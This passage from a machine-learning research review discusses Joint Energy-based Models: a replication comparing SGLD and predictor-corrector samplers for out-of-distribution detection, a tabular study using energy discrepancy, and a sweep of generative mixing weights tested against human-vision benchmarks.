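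Knopov also tried refining each test image with 20 sampling steps before measuring its energy. This made detection worse in all ten combinations of checkpoint and collection. At epoch 105 of the first run, AUROC fell from 0.568 to 0.500 on SVHN and from 0.781 to 0.591 on the LSUN scenes. A likely reason is that the steps move every image towards low energy, which removes much of the difference in energy that the detector relies on.

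### A comparison of samplers and the number of runs it needs

The replication's main purpose was to compare SGLD with a predictor-corrector sampler, which diffusion models use. The predictor moves an image from one noise level to the next, and the corrector then takes a Langevin step at the new level. The length of the predictor's step depends on the difference between adjacent noise levels. In JEM the noise level never changes, so this difference is zero and the predictor would not move the image. Knopov therefore replaced the predictor with a gradient step without noise.

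With 40 gradient steps per update, the adapted predictor-corrector sampler is almost the same as SGLD, except that it adds noise at only half of the steps. For small steps, this roughly halves the sampling temperature, which is unlikely to have a large effect. The average AUROC over the five collections was 0.708 for the two predictor-corrector runs and 0.702 for the two SGLD runs. When Knopov compared all four runs at the same epoch, SGLD led by 0.009 at epoch 90 and trailed by 0.018 at epoch 105. SGLD was clearly better only at generating images from noise, with an FID of 52.9 against 57.8 for the predictor-corrector sampler, and that test used a single trained model.

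Most of the uncertainty in this comparison comes from the training runs. Resampling only the test images gives a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.007 for the predictor-corrector sampler's lead, which suggests a small but real advantage. Resampling the training runs as well widens the interval to between −0.005 and 0.016, which includes zero. Error bars based on test images alone are therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

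Two runs per method are too few to settle the question. Knopov estimates that showing that the two samplers are equivalent to within 0.01 would take about 12 runs of each, or about 680 hours on an A100 GPU.

The replication shows how unreliable JEM's detection is, but not whether the generative term helps or harms it, because it includes no plain classifier trained with the same code and scored on the same five collections. A test of the generative term could need fewer runs if its effect is large. The final SVHN results of the two SGLD runs, 0.568 and 0.606, imply a standard deviation of about 0.027, though an estimate from two runs is very rough. At that level of variation, about six runs at each weight would detect a difference of 0.05 four times out of five. The joint runs would take about 170 GPU-hours, and the plain classifiers far less.

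### Joint training on tables

In November 2026, d'Hondt and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison of joint models and a plain classifier, using tabular data instead of images. Their plain classifier has the same hidden layers as their JEMs and trains for the same 2,000 updates, but on cross-entropy alone. They ran every method with five seeds on each dataset.

One of their JEMs uses SGLD. The other, JEM-ED, replaces the chains with energy discrepancy, a loss that compares each real row x with M altered copies of it:

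$$\log\Bigl[w + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\bigl(E(x) - E(x_j)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The method makes each copy x_j by adding noise to the row twice and sometimes redrawing a categorical entry at random. The constant w keeps the estimate stable. The loss falls when the real row has lower energy than its copies. With four copies per row, training JEM-ED took 3 to 108 times less computation than training the SGLD version with 20 steps, depending on the type of table.

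On the five larger tables, JEM-ED classified about as well as the plain network (85.4% against 85.3%), while the SGLD version reached only 82.7%. On the 24 smaller tables, joint training mainly improved calibration, lowering the expected calibration error from 0.146 for the plain network to 0.121 for JEM-ED and 0.077 for the SGLD version. d'Hondt and colleagues suggest that the generative term acts as a regulariser on small tables, keeping the classifier from fitting its training data too closely.

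The plain network was a weak baseline on the small tables. It trained without early stopping, dropout or weight decay, and its learning rate was ten times that of the SGLD version. Its average cross-entropy on test rows was 1.52, worse than the 0.83 that predicting the class frequencies for every row would have given. Standard remedies for overfitting might therefore bring a similar improvement without any density training.

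D'Hondt and colleagues did not measure detection, which they list among the tasks they left out. The original JEM was well calibrated but a weak detector, so measuring calibration on familiar rows can't replace a test of detection. JEM-ED may also be poorly suited to detection. Its altered copies stay close to real rows, so no term in the loss directly raises the energy of a row far from all the training data. Researchers could measure detection with a small addition to this set-up, by leaving a class out of each table as Elflein and colleagues did.

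### Eleven weights in one network

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the weight itself most fully, in a May 2026 study of human vision. They asked whether networks perceive images more as people do when they learn to classify or when they learn the distribution of images. Earlier comparisons had used different networks for the two tasks. Theirs used JEMs at eleven settings of a mixing weight α, from pure classification (α = 0) to pure density modelling (α = 1). For CIFAR-10, they used the original JEM's 28-layer architecture and three seeds per setting.

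The most human-like network was a mixture on all six benchmarks. One benchmark compares the network's label probabilities with the spread of about 51 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image, and the match was closest at α = 0.8. Another compares the parts of an image that influence the network with the parts that people mark as informative, and the best setting was α = 0.3. For judging how glossy a surface looks, the best setting was α = 0.5.

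A third benchmark uses images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another. As α rose, the networks relied more on shape, and the best mixtures classified nearly 70% of the images by outline. This is relevant to detection because it shows that the generative term can change which features a fixed network uses. In contrast, the density of the label-free energy models of Elflein and colleagues depended on smoothness. But the shape results concern the labels the network assigns, not its density, and they come from ImageNet models that work on compressed images.

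The study also reports "out-of-distribution" results. Chang Ortega and colleagues altered pictures of known objects, for example by lowering the contrast, adding noise or turning them into sketches, and measured how often the networks still chose the correct label. This does not test the detection of unfamiliar inputs. A detector trained on photographs might be right to flag a sketch of a dog as unfamiliar, even though the benchmark requires the network to label it a dog. A network with high accuracy on the altered pictures could therefore be good or bad at detection.

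This sweep's design is the closest to an isolating test, since it includes the plain classifier, keeps the architecture and data fixed, and repeats the training. The weight may not be the only thing that changed, however. The paper gives ranges for the learning rate, sampling noise and dropout, so these may have differed between settings, and the team chose the purely generative CIFAR-10 model's checkpoint by its FID. The eleven settings and three seeds make 33 CIFAR-10 networks. Measuring their LSE on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the other usual datasets would take one forward pass per image and no further training.
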